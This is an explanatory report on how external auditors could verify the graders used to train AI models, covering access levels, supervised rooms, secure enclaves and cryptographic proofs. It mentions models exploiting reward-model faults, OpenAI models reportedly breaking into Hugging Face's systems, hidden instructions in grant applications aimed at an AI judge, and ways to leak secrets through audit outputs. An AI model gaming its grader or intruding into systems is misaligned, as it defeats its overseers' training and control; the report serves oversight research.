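Auditors also can't rely on the developer's honesty alone. Before anyone noticed the error that exposed Claude's reasoning to the reward code, Anthropic could have sincerely assured an auditor that the code never received that text. A developer's report of its own mistake is fairly credible, since it has little reason to invent one, but a report of no mistakes is only as reliable as the search for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't measured how well its checks of training tasks work, and that they missed some faulty tasks.

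An auditor can make selective disclosure harder in several ways:

- **Choose the sample.** The developer first provides a complete index of episodes, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then picks episodes at random.
- **Check the totals.** If the run's settings imply 1,024,000 episodes and the index lists 950,000, the developer has to explain what happened to the other 74,000.
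- **Repeat part of the training.** Starting from one checkpoint, the auditor runs the training code on the logged episodes and rewards. The result should closely match the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, some of the code or records probably differ from those the developer used.

A determined developer could still fabricate a consistent set of records, though attested logs would make this harder.

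Reviewing evidence the developer supplies can still be useful. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside assessors reviewed the company's methods and results because few outsiders could have run the large experiments themselves. The assessors found gaps that mattered to the decision, which OpenAI says were then addressed. But such a review mainly tests the evidence presented and may miss problems the developer never looked for.

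Working inside the company doesn't guarantee full access either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by Redwood and the evaluation group METR, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The paper recommends that developers give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should share with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that will examine training incentives at OpenAI and allows Apollo to explain the limits of its work publicly.

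Some records may not exist by the time an auditor asks for them. If the developer saved each answer and its final reward but not the text the grader received, the auditor may be unable to tell whether that text included the model's reasoning. The auditor and developer should therefore agree, before the training run begins, on what to save.

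## What each level gives away, and how interfaces and supervised rooms limit it

A developer that opens a grader to an auditor takes four main risks. Someone could copy the grader, or a model could learn to satisfy it without doing the task. Private data could leak, and rivals could learn how the developer trains its models. The developer can reduce these risks by offering a lower access level, or by giving deep access and controlling what the auditor takes away.

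### What the developer could lose

A reward model is trained on many thousands of human choices that the developer paid for, so a rival with a good copy would get much of the value of that data for free. A judge that runs on a public language model may be even easier to copy, since only its instructions and settings are secret.

Knowledge of a grader's faults can also make the grader less useful. If an auditor's report lists phrases that raise the score, and a later model is trained on that report, the model might exploit those faults from the start of its reinforcement learning. The model in Anthropic's hidden-objective game exploited some reward-model errors that it had only read about, although its training on other errors may have helped. An auditor can reduce the risk by giving the developer the details first and publishing them once the grader is fixed.

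The privacy risk depends on whose text the auditor works with. An auditor who writes all the test answers learns little about users from the scores. Activations recorded on users' conversations can reveal what those conversations contain. An auditor who wants to know which training comparisons produced a preference in the grader has to see those comparisons.

Some access also reveals part of a network's architecture. A layer's activations for one token contain as many numbers as the layer is wide, so a single record reveals the layer's width. In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

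In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated risks of this kind for closed AI models. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. The table shows some of their ratings, which they call indicative.

| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering |
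|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium |

They also rated the risk of someone using queries to get around safeguards as high. That risk hardly applies to an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number and so can't write malware. Tampering could be worse with a grader, since a change to the live version would affect every model trained against it. Auditors should therefore make their changes to a separate copy.

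### How much data each level releases

The table compares the data released by one query. It assumes 4 bytes for a score and 2 bytes for every other number.

| What the auditor receives | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One score | | 4 bytes |
| The probability of every possible token at one position | 150,000 × 2 bytes | 300 kB |
| One layer's activations for 1,000 tokens | 4,096 × 1,000 × 2 bytes | About 8 MB |
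| The gradient of the score with respect to those activations | 4,096 × 1,000 × 2 bytes | About 8 MB |
| The gradient with respect to 8 billion weights | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| The score after an intervention | | 4 bytes |

The details of an offer can change these sizes greatly. An interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens, using 4 bytes to identify each token and 4 for its probability, releases 160 bytes instead of 300 kB. All 32 layers of the Skywork reward model would produce about 260 MB of activations for a 1,000-token answer.

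### Why a small amount of data can be enough

The amount of data a grader gives out is a poor guide to the risk of someone copying the grader. People who want to copy it already have the answers they submitted, so they need only its verdicts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a larger one. Recording which answer won takes one bit per comparison, or about 38 kB for all 300,000, which is an eighth of the size of one full set of token probabilities.

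With unlimited scores, an imitator could keep correcting the copy wherever it disagreed with the original. Language models have the same weakness. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that someone can cheaply improve a weak model by training it on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues also cite research in which researchers recovered part of a commercial language model and some of another model's training text.

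A copy of a grader made from its scores would probably be imperfect. The results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that selecting answers strongly for the copy's score would eventually make them worse by the original grader's standard. A rival could still use the copy for mild selection, or improve it with human choices it collected itself.

The developer could limit the number of queries to, for example, 10,000 scores. That would be enough for most paired edits, which need a few hundred pairs each. But training a small model against the grader takes hundreds of thousands of scores, about as many as someone might need to imitate the grader. For that test, the developer could run the training on its own servers, keep the scores there, and give the auditor only the small model's answers from before and after training.

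### Structured access

A developer may not be able to publish the harmless information about a grader while holding back the rest. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives an example from another kind of model. Microsoft researchers were concerned that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they released the model without the code needed to produce text from it. Users who found replacement code online could use the model fully, and the rest couldn't get any text out of it. A developer also can't take information back after releasing it, or stop people from passing it on.

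Shevlane's alternative is **structured access**, which lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them what they would need to rebuild it. This requires two kinds of control:

- Use controls determine who can use the system, and for what.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from evading those rules by altering the system or building their own version.

For a grader, the use controls could let named auditors run agreed tests. The other controls could keep the weights on the developer's servers and limit how many scores leave them.

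Structured access can also cover a network's internals. Shevlane's example of revealing only one fact is a sniffer dog, which signals whether a bag contains explosives without showing what else is in it. Similarly, the developer's server could train a probe for wrong dates and report only its AUROC.

To find out what such an interface would need to offer, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, relied only on a company's interface. Those papers used models that the researchers' own organizations had built or that anyone could download. But Bucknall and Trager point out that training a probe may not require seeing the activations, and that a researcher can learn from removing part of a network without knowing the original values.

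The researchers interviewed disagreed about how much an interface could hide. One thought an interface could let auditors map some of a model's internal processes without seeing the numbers. Another thought any such interface would reveal how many components the network has and how large they are. Interfaces may therefore protect a grader's weights better than its design.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API", an interface that lets outside researchers see token probabilities, train models further and keep using old versions. Access to old versions is especially important for graders, because an auditor may need the version that was in use at a particular point in a training run.

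### Running the experiment next to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows how this can work. It is a research service that runs large open models on shared computers, described by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*. An experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary code, using a library called NNsight.
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations, which specifies the values to read from the network, the calculations to do, and any values to write back.
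3. NDIF's servers carry out these operations while the model processes the text.
4. The servers return only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the text "The truth is the" and sets three activations in one layer to 10, which changes the model's next word from "truth" to "lie". The researcher needs only the final output to see this effect. The system used for this experiment can also return gradients or run further training.

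Using this arrangement for a grader could greatly reduce the data that leaves the developer's servers. The table gives figures for three of the tests described earlier, again with 4,096 activations per layer.

| Test | Internal data used | Result returned |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test a probe for wrong dates on 2,000 answers | 16 MB of activations | One AUROC, 4 bytes |
| Find which of 20 words moved the score | 164 kB of gradients | 20 contributions, 80 bytes |
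| Replace one layer's activations at the last token | 8 kB of activations | One score, 4 bytes |

NDIF would not protect a private grader well enough. It hosts models whose weights are already public, and its users work with a copy of the parameters and choose what to save. A developer would need to add rules about which results users can take out, and watch for small results that add up, because 4,096 requests for one activation each reveal as much as one request for the whole layer.

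NDIF would make this easier because it accepts graphs built from a known set of operations, which a developer could inspect before running them. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run any code they liked, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer a service like NDIF for closed models, but their paper doesn't demonstrate this.

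Strict rules also make an audit less informative. An auditor who sees only an AUROC of 0.95 can't tell whether the probe fails on one kind of date. The probe's prediction for each of the 2,000 answers would show this and take up only 8 kB. Exploratory work is harder to do through an interface. To name the features of a sparse autoencoder, for example, auditors have to read many passages that activate them, and can't say in advance which passages they will need.

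The developer may also learn too much about the audit. If it can see every test, it could train the grader to pass them. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal in which auditors write their code using mock data and have it run on the real system. The developer could still read the code, though, and the auditor can't be sure that the server used the right grader. Secure enclaves could help with both problems.

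### When the developer controls the interface

Developers can also withdraw an interface. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how social media companies did this. In 2021 Twitter offered approved academics up to 10 million posts a month. By the end of 2023 the company, now called X, had ended that program and was charging up to $5,000 a month for access. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in August 2024. An audit agreement should therefore fix the interface, query limits and price for the whole audit.

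An independent body could run the arrangement or decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a structured access program with an independent mediator. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to allow. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists outside access to models and privacy-preserving access to datasets as unsolved technical problems.

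### Three proposed access levels

In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access so that developers and evaluators can say more precisely what they are agreeing to. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to saved training versions and versions without safety training | Basic facts about training data, the system prompt, and details of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
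| AL2 | Token probabilities and further training on the evaluator's data | Deployment settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and further training toward a goal the evaluator sets | A breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They considered AL2 within developers' reach in January 2026 and described AL3 as more experimental.

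These levels would need some changes for graders. Further training, a kind of intervention, is available at AL2, but activations aren't available until AL3. An auditor with AL2 access to a reward model could test whether a repaired fault comes back after more training, but couldn't train a probe to find out whether the model's activations reflect wrong dates. AL2's token probabilities would also be no use with an ordinary reward model.

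The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues suggest are mostly common security practices, such as accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to the task, logs of every operation and confidentiality agreements. For evaluators who have to be on site, they add review rooms, escorts and background checks. They acknowledge that these measures take staff time, and suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation.

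Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers check the pattern of queries for signs of copying, and that contracts forbid auditors from collecting outputs to train an imitation. Both measures would suit graders particularly well. They also found that stolen logins and accounts left open after an evaluation increase the risk for every type of access, so even an audit that uses only scores needs accounts that expire.

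### Supervised rooms

Remote access has the disadvantage of sending data and login details over the internet. Charnock and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers can give deeper access more safely on their own premises, where they can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what leaves the building. Handing over the model files is much riskier. Meta shared its model LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

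In US patent cases, experts for one side may need to read the other side's secret source code. They read it on a secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers, who log each inspection, and they can't take copies away. Auditors could use the same arrangement for a verifier's code, a judge's instructions or the code that combines rewards, all of which they can understand by reading. A reward model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them would reveal little, so the computer in the room would have to run the model. With enough computing power, the room could then support every level of access from scores to interventions. Access would be harder to enforce than in patent cases, because a court can penalize a company that withholds code, but a developer that volunteers for an audit can usually refuse.

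The US Census Bureau's research data centers are secure rooms where approved researchers analyze confidential records about people and businesses. The researchers swear to protect the records, and staff review results before releasing them. A room like this could give auditors a grader's activations and gradients while allowing only summaries out, such as the average effect of an edit. But summaries protect people better than graders. An average income reveals very little about any one household, while a reader who learns that confident wrong answers gain 1.5 points knows how to exploit the grader. Reviewers who worked for the developer would also have a conflict of interest, since they would decide whether to release criticism of their employer. An independent reviewer could avoid this, or the agreement could list the only permitted reasons for withholding a result.

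Trusted research environments use similar checks for health data. Researchers log in to a secure system, often remotely, analyze patients' records there, and take out only the results that staff approve. This would work well for a grader's training records, including users' conversations and the choices people made between answers. The grader could run inside the same system, which would allow any of the five levels. Staff can remove patients' names from health records before researchers see them, but there is no comparable way to make a reward model less sensitive while leaving it intact for the audit. A grader also produces a new score for every text the auditor submits. Thousands of results that each look harmless could together be enough to copy the grader, so staff would have to consider everything already released before approving more.

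Bank supervisors deal with the risks of on-site work partly by limiting what inspectors can do. Banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems. Read-only access to a grader could cover everything up to gradients, but interventions would require a separate copy that the auditor could change.

The second is to restrict where auditors can work afterwards, since a supervised room can't stop them from remembering what they saw. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would make most sense for auditors with access to activations, interventions or training records, who learn the most about a developer's methods. But the bank rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, and it doesn't stop them from joining a rival bank. To protect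 its methods, a developer needs a restriction on working for competitors, which Charnock and colleagues also suggest. That restriction would have to be narrow, because few organizations are qualified to do this work, and a ban on auditing competing developers would leave each developer with even fewer to choose from.

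## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Secure enclaves use hardware to show which grader is running and to hide the auditor's test questions from the developer. A supervised room doesn't guarantee either of these. Cryptographic proofs can also show which grader produced a score, but they don't usually hide the questions from the developer.

### Privacy on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations should protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and that current methods do little for the evaluator. They define the problem with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it needs from the other, with D for developer and A for auditor. A mutual privacy problem exists when

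P_D ∩ R_A and P_A ∩ R_D are both non-empty

An auditor checking a reward model may need activations that the developer wants to keep private. The developer may want to read the auditor's queries to check that the auditor stays within agreed limits, but this would reveal the test questions to the developer.

Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that knows the test with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position, and ran weaker emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect it.

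Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to keeping auditors' methods secret. The first is that secrecy makes the auditors' own work harder to check, to which they reply that an accreditation body could vet auditors. The second is that developers can help more if they know the method. Anthropic said after an early outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think giving auditors more access and information would provide much of the same benefit.

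Whether auditors need to keep their test questions secret from the developer depends partly on timing. A developer can't go back and change a grader it has already used in training. If it can prove which grader it used, it can read the questions without spoiling the audit. The auditor would still need to keep the questions secret to reuse them on the next grader.

### An enclave audit, step by step

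A secure enclave keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, so the company that runs the machine can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two organizations with secrets can share an enclave. For example, a developer could supply a reward model and an auditor could supply 400 pairs of answers that differ only in tone.

1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it with agreed software. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
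2. Each side requests an attestation. The chip signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software it has loaded. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
3. Each side compares the hashes with the expected ones. Ideally, anyone can calculate these by building the software from its public source code.
4. The two sides exchange mock versions of the reward model and test set, so that each can write code that will work with the real ones.
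5. Each side uploads its code and its secret data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. Each side reads the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave scores the 800 answers and releases the agreed result, such as the average bonus for a confident tone. It then shuts down.

The signature in step 2 relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip creates a separate key to encrypt its memory each time an enclave starts, and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

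The code may also contain secrets. Either side can black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The functions on that list, such as adding two arrays, can't send data out.

| | What it learns | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The result, and the developer's code apart from hidden parts | The chip maker, the cloud company and the shared software |
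| Developer | The auditor's code apart from hidden parts, and the result if the agreement allows it | The same, and its own check that the result reveals nothing extra |
| Cloud company | That a job ran, and for how long | Nothing about the audit |

Cheating is still possible with an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that the chip maker and the cloud company could break the protection by working together, and that a leak of the chip's secret numbers would also defeat it.

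### The trials so far

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested this approach with the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's confidential data (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

| Stage | What AISI could see | What Anthropic could see |
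|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Its own data and a mock model | Its own model and mock data |
| Approval | All the evaluation code and the model's architecture, but not the weights | All the evaluation code, but not the questions |
| Run | Neither side could see inside the enclave | Neither side could see inside the enclave |

Only the researcher who started the run received the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. But the trial's own report says that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

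These times are a poor guide to a frontier model, which may need many connected machines. The trial didn't test that setup, and it didn't hide the model's architecture or AISI's code. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved and the remaining work to be engineering. That seems optimistic, because the trial's report says researchers still need to study whether the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model.

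The 2024 trial also missed the central goal of protecting two organizations' real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had met this goal with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The auditing institute AVERI tested the model on a single H100 chip, using unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private prompts.

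AVERI had to accept some compromises. Google's code for running the model used proprietary functions that would have been hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an exact copy of part of the system software. Google also developed the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. An auditor of a grader could depend less on the developer by asking for a cloud company that the developer doesn't own.

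### A confidential grader of grant applications

Both trials tested a model's answers, but an enclave can also hold a grader. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, published a design for this in April. In the design, a judge gives grant applications preliminary scores, and a human panel makes the final decision. It has four parties:

- The **applicant** submits a proposal and wants a high score.
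- The **agency** runs the evaluation and keeps the rubric secret, so applicants can't write their proposals to fit it.
- The **model provider** supplies the language model and the computers.
- The **auditor**, which may be an appeals board, checks disputed evaluations.

The agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. When an application arrives, a program records a hash of the original file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the judge, and records a hash of the cleaned version. The judge then scores that version inside the enclave. The enclave signs a record containing the score, the time, both hashes and a measurement of the model and rubric it loaded.

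If an applicant appeals, the auditor can confirm that the approved judge scored the right file and that nobody changed the score afterwards. But Bicakci stresses that this doesn't show the score was fair. A judge that marks down applicants from small universities would produce equally valid records. The auditor could find this fault by swapping the university's name in the file. An enclave could run this test without revealing the rubric.

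Bicakci also argues that applicants can't systematically exploit a judge whose behavior they can't observe. But in this design the agency sends them score reports, so frequent applicants could compare reports and work out what raises a score. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved hashes itself, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body.

A developer could keep similar records for a training grader. The model being trained would correspond to the applicant, since it also submits answers and benefits from any weakness in the grader.

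### Fingerprints recorded during training

An enclave can prove which grader it ran in the audit, but the developer may have trained with a different one. Goyal and colleagues' swapped-response experiment showed that substitution is hard to detect from outputs and activations. Comparing the audited grader with a fingerprint recorded during training is a much stronger check.

A standard hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, for example 64 characters long. Changing one weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Each time the developer starts using a new version of the grader, it would hash the grader's weights, settings and the code that prepares its input, then give the hash and the training step to an outside body. In the audit, the enclave would hash the grader it loads, and the auditor would compare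 that hash with the one the outside body holds.

The developer would hash a verifier's source code and tests, and for a judge it would hash the instructions too. The instructions can be short enough for someone to guess the wording and check each guess against the hash, so the developer should add a secret random number to them before hashing. A developer that rents the judge's language model can't hash its weights, so the company that runs the model would have to.

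A matching hash proves only that the developer had this grader when it recorded the hash. The developer could have recorded a clean grader and trained with another. To link the grader to the training run, the developer would record a hash of each episode's text and score as the run proceeds, and the enclave would later rescore a random sample. If a different grader had scored 1% of the episodes, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would have to allow for tiny differences between the same grader's scores on different machines.

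*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar mixture of random checks and records committed in advance. The proposed system would repeat the computations on several kinds of hardware, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on one manufacturer.

The developer could also run the grader in an enclave throughout training and have the enclave sign every score. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) puts the usual slowdown from this kind of protection at about 5–7%. An auditor would still need to check that the training code used the signed scores.

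These methods would bring audits closer to the highest assurance level that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes. At that level, an auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer. In January, the paper judged that this level was not yet feasible.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular grader produced a score, without revealing the grader's weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that lets it prove facts about them later. When it scores an answer, it also computes a proof that the score came from those weights and that answer, and anyone can check this proof.

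Most of a neural network's work is multiplying numbers and adding up the results. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain, a method called sumcheck can verify a very long sum in a few steps. Suppose the developer has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that they add up to 10. The method treats them as the values of a function at the corners of a square:

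f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 4, f(1,1) = 2

The function changes in a straight line along each axis, which also fixes its value everywhere outside the square.

1. The developer sends the line 4 + 2x, which gives the sum of the first two numbers at x = 0 and of the last two at x = 1. The auditor checks that 4 + 6 = 10 and picks a random x, say 5, where the line gives 14.
2. The developer sends the values of f along x = 5, which form the line 8 − 2y. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 14, then picks a random y, say 3, where the line gives 2.
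3. The developer uses the commitment to prove that f(5,3) is 2.

If the developer had claimed the sum was 11, it would have had to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random x. The developer would then have to keep sending false lines, and the last value would not match the commitment. Real systems pick x from an enormous range of numbers, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. For steps that aren't simple sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

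Sumcheck alone doesn't keep the numbers secret. In the example, the auditor learned that the two pairs add up to 4 and 6. Zero-knowledge systems hide such values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system without this protection and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

In the table, the results for Sable and the description of FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg. The figures for the older system zkLLM come from Xia and colleagues. The systems use different hardware and security settings, so the times aren't directly comparable.

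| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 19 MB | Yes |

In April, Bicakci considered cryptographic proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, but that assessment was out of date by November. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a text. This is a drawback for proving a long reply, but it matters less for a grader because a reward model scores an answer in one pass.

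Sable costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving 300 randomly chosen scores would cost about $19, and proving all 1,024,000 scores in the small training run described earlier about $65,500. The developer would also need to commit to the weights of each version of the grader. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

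A bigger problem is that these proofs may not apply to the exact grader used in training. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round slightly differently depending on how they run the calculation. Sable and FlashProve therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the converted version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A converted reward model's scores might also differ from the original's, perhaps by more than the bias the auditor wants to measure. The developer could avoid this by using the converted grader from the start of training.

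Proofs also protect the auditor less than enclaves do. Bucknall and colleagues note that two earlier proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs let the developer see the whole audit. To produce a proof, the developer normally has to run the grader on the auditor's answers.

### Which tests suit an enclave

An enclave works well when both sides can agree on the whole test in advance.

| Access level | Suits an enclave | Harder in an enclave |
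|---|---|---|
| Scores | Paired edits and agreement with trusted labels | Writing new questions after seeing odd scores |
| Token probabilities | Expected scores and calibration | Reading individual verdicts to understand an error |
| Activations | Training a probe on prepared answers and reporting its AUROC | Naming features or looking for unexpected ones |
| Gradients | Finding which words moved the scores in a fixed set | Deciding whether a suspicious phrase is a real fault |
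| Interventions | Replacing a fixed list of network parts | Choosing the next part to test |

Open-ended work is harder, as it is through a restricted interface, because the auditor has to see intermediate results before choosing the next step. If agreeing on each step took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, 50 steps would take more than 23 hours. A supervised room is better for this kind of work.

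The hardware can already support deep access. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain used eight chips inside an enclave to record activations from GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company provided the enclave service, report that the protection made recording about 33% slower. The recording tool sends many separate instructions from the main processor to the AI chips, and encryption slows that traffic.

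That figure leaves out the time needed to record activations. In another set of timings from the same tests, an ordinary run without protection took 0.445 seconds. Recording activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding the protection raised it to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the original. That slowdown is probably acceptable for an audit of a few thousand answers, but it would add a lot of computing time for millions.

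An AI investigator that both sides approved in advance could do some of the open-ended work inside the enclave, studying the activations and releasing only a report. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explores this kind of replacement for a trusted third party. However, the investigator in AuditBench often overlooked useful evidence, and if an investigator in the enclave did the same, nobody outside could check the activations to see what it had missed.

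### Leaks and hardware flaws

An enclave controls which code runs, but the approved result can still reveal too much. An auditor could write a program that reports a probe's AUROC and hides secret text in the digits after the decimal point. An 8-byte number can hold eight characters, so 250 results could leak a judge's 2,000-character rubric. Rounding each AUROC to two decimal places would raise the number of results needed to about 2,400. Stealing a reward model's 16 GB of weights would take two billion unrounded results, so a judge's rubric is much easier to steal this way than a large network's weights.

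The two sides should therefore agree on the code, how its results are rounded, and how many times it can run. Staff at census research centers check results before release, but an enclave can enforce such limits automatically.

Written reports are harder to control. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes using a separate language model to monitor and paraphrase the output of models in an enclave. Paraphrasing could disrupt a message hidden in the choice of words, but it wouldn't help if the report openly listed which phrases raise a score, since that may be the finding the auditor needs to report.

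Enclaves, or trusted execution environments (TEEs), also have hardware flaws. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing, or by disturbing the chip to cause errors. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) says it is unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable for AI oversight.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that an enclave doesn't keep its starting program secret, because the processor needs that program unencrypted to begin. If a verifier's code is confidential, the developer should start the enclave with a minimal public program and then load the verifier in encrypted form.

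Repeating an audit on chips from two manufacturers would make a false result less likely, since both chips would have to fail in the same way. But it would also put the grader's weights on a second kind of chip, and a flaw in either could leak them. If the developer's main concern is theft, it may be better to run the full audit on one kind of chip and use zero-knowledge proofs to check a small sample of the scores.

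## What developers have granted and what law can require

Supervised rooms and secure enclaves could give an auditor deep access to a grader, but so far developers have mostly given outside assessors trained models, transcripts and monitoring records. None of the access terms below mentions reward models or judges by name, although a developer could interpret some of the terms to include them.

### The September pledges

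In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can see its internal systems. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also signaled general support for the idea.

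"Employee-like" is vague, since a salesperson and an engineer who maintains reward code see very different things. In their September proposal for the research organization GovAI, Charnock and colleagues suggest a more precise standard, under which evaluators would see as much as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as much as senior alignment researchers. People in those jobs can probably query the company's reward models and read its judges' instructions, so this standard would usually give evaluators access to graders.

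The proposal covers at least three areas: how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Serious incidents would trigger extra investigations. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

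Graders fit best under alignment, which includes checking for reward hacking at every stage of a model's development. The proposal's examples of infrastructure for evaluators are monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and internal models. A training environment normally contains a grader, but a developer could give access to the environment and still withhold its reward model.

OpenAI published its own priorities on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. One question for assessors is whether training methods reward deception, getting around restrictions or reward hacking. This is effectively a question about graders, and assessors would need the training records to answer it. OpenAI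 also wants assessors to test its safeguards with "grey box access", a term with no fixed meaning.

A week later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to training graders, which have already shaped the model by the time the developer releases it.

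### OpenAI's November pilot

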